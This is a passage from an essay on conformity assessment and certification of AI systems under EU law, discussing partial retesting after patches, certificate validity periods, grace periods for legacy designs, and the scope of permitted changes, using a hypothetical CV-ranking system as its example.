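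Testing only what a change affects makes the review shorter. EU product rules already allow this. CERRE reports that the *Blue Guide* doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. However, the judgment about what a change affects can be wrong, as Anthropic's was when it instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short. Limited tests are therefore reasonable for getting a patch into service, as long as the assessor repeats the full set at regular intervals.

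A short validity period removes much of the incentive to avoid software updates. CV Ranker's certificate lasts six months from the last day of testing, so a company that never updates must still seek renewal, and the assessor can refuse if the system has known vulnerabilities. Because six months is a long time to leave a serious vulnerability open, the assessor can also make patching a condition of the certificate, so that pinning no longer discourages prompt patching. For example, the certificate could end if the company leaves a critical fix uninstalled for 30 days.

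EU law gives providers an incentive to keep old designs. A recital of the European Union's Digital Omnibus confirms a grace period for high-risk systems of a type and model that reached the market before the new rules apply. Providers can keep selling new units without extra requirements as long as the design stays the same, but a significant change to the design brings in the full requirements. An ordinary security patch should not count as significant, but a provider who is unsure whether a larger improvement would count has a reason to postpone it.

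These measures answer most of the objection when the assessor can respond within days. They work less well for a small vendor whose assessor has a long queue. Before a scheme penalises anyone for an unreviewed patch, it should publish how long its reviews take.

### When the permitted range is too wide

A vendor that wants fewer reviews will ask for a longer list of approved changes. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice for providers under the AI Act, because a broad initial assessment means fewer later changes count as unforeseen. At the extreme, the list could permit "any model that performs equally well in the vendor's own tests". The certificate would then describe how the vendor works, much like a management system certificate, while still appearing to describe a product.

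If the list allows three versions of each of CV Ranker's seven components, there are 3^7, or 2,187, possible systems. Running the name-swap test on all of them would take more than 2.6 million pairs of CVs. If only the model and the system prompt may vary, there are nine combinations, which an assessor could realistically test. Testing each part separately is not enough, because the same framework or prompt can help one model and harm another.

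A permitted range is easier to defend if the assessor has tested its limits, such as the highest permitted value of a spending cap. The assessor can't test future versions of a model that the company retrains every month, so the list needs a fixed test set, a pass mark and a maximum number of attempts, as in an FDA plan. The company should not train on that test set, and the assessor should sometimes run the test itself.

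The relying party also needs to know which changes are permitted. A buyer who reads "CV Ranker 2.3 and permitted updates" can't tell whether the updates are spelling corrections or a different model. The certificate should state the permitted changes in plain words and link to a list of the versions released under them, with each version's hash, date and test result. If most of those versions have had no outside test, the buyer is relying mainly on the vendor.
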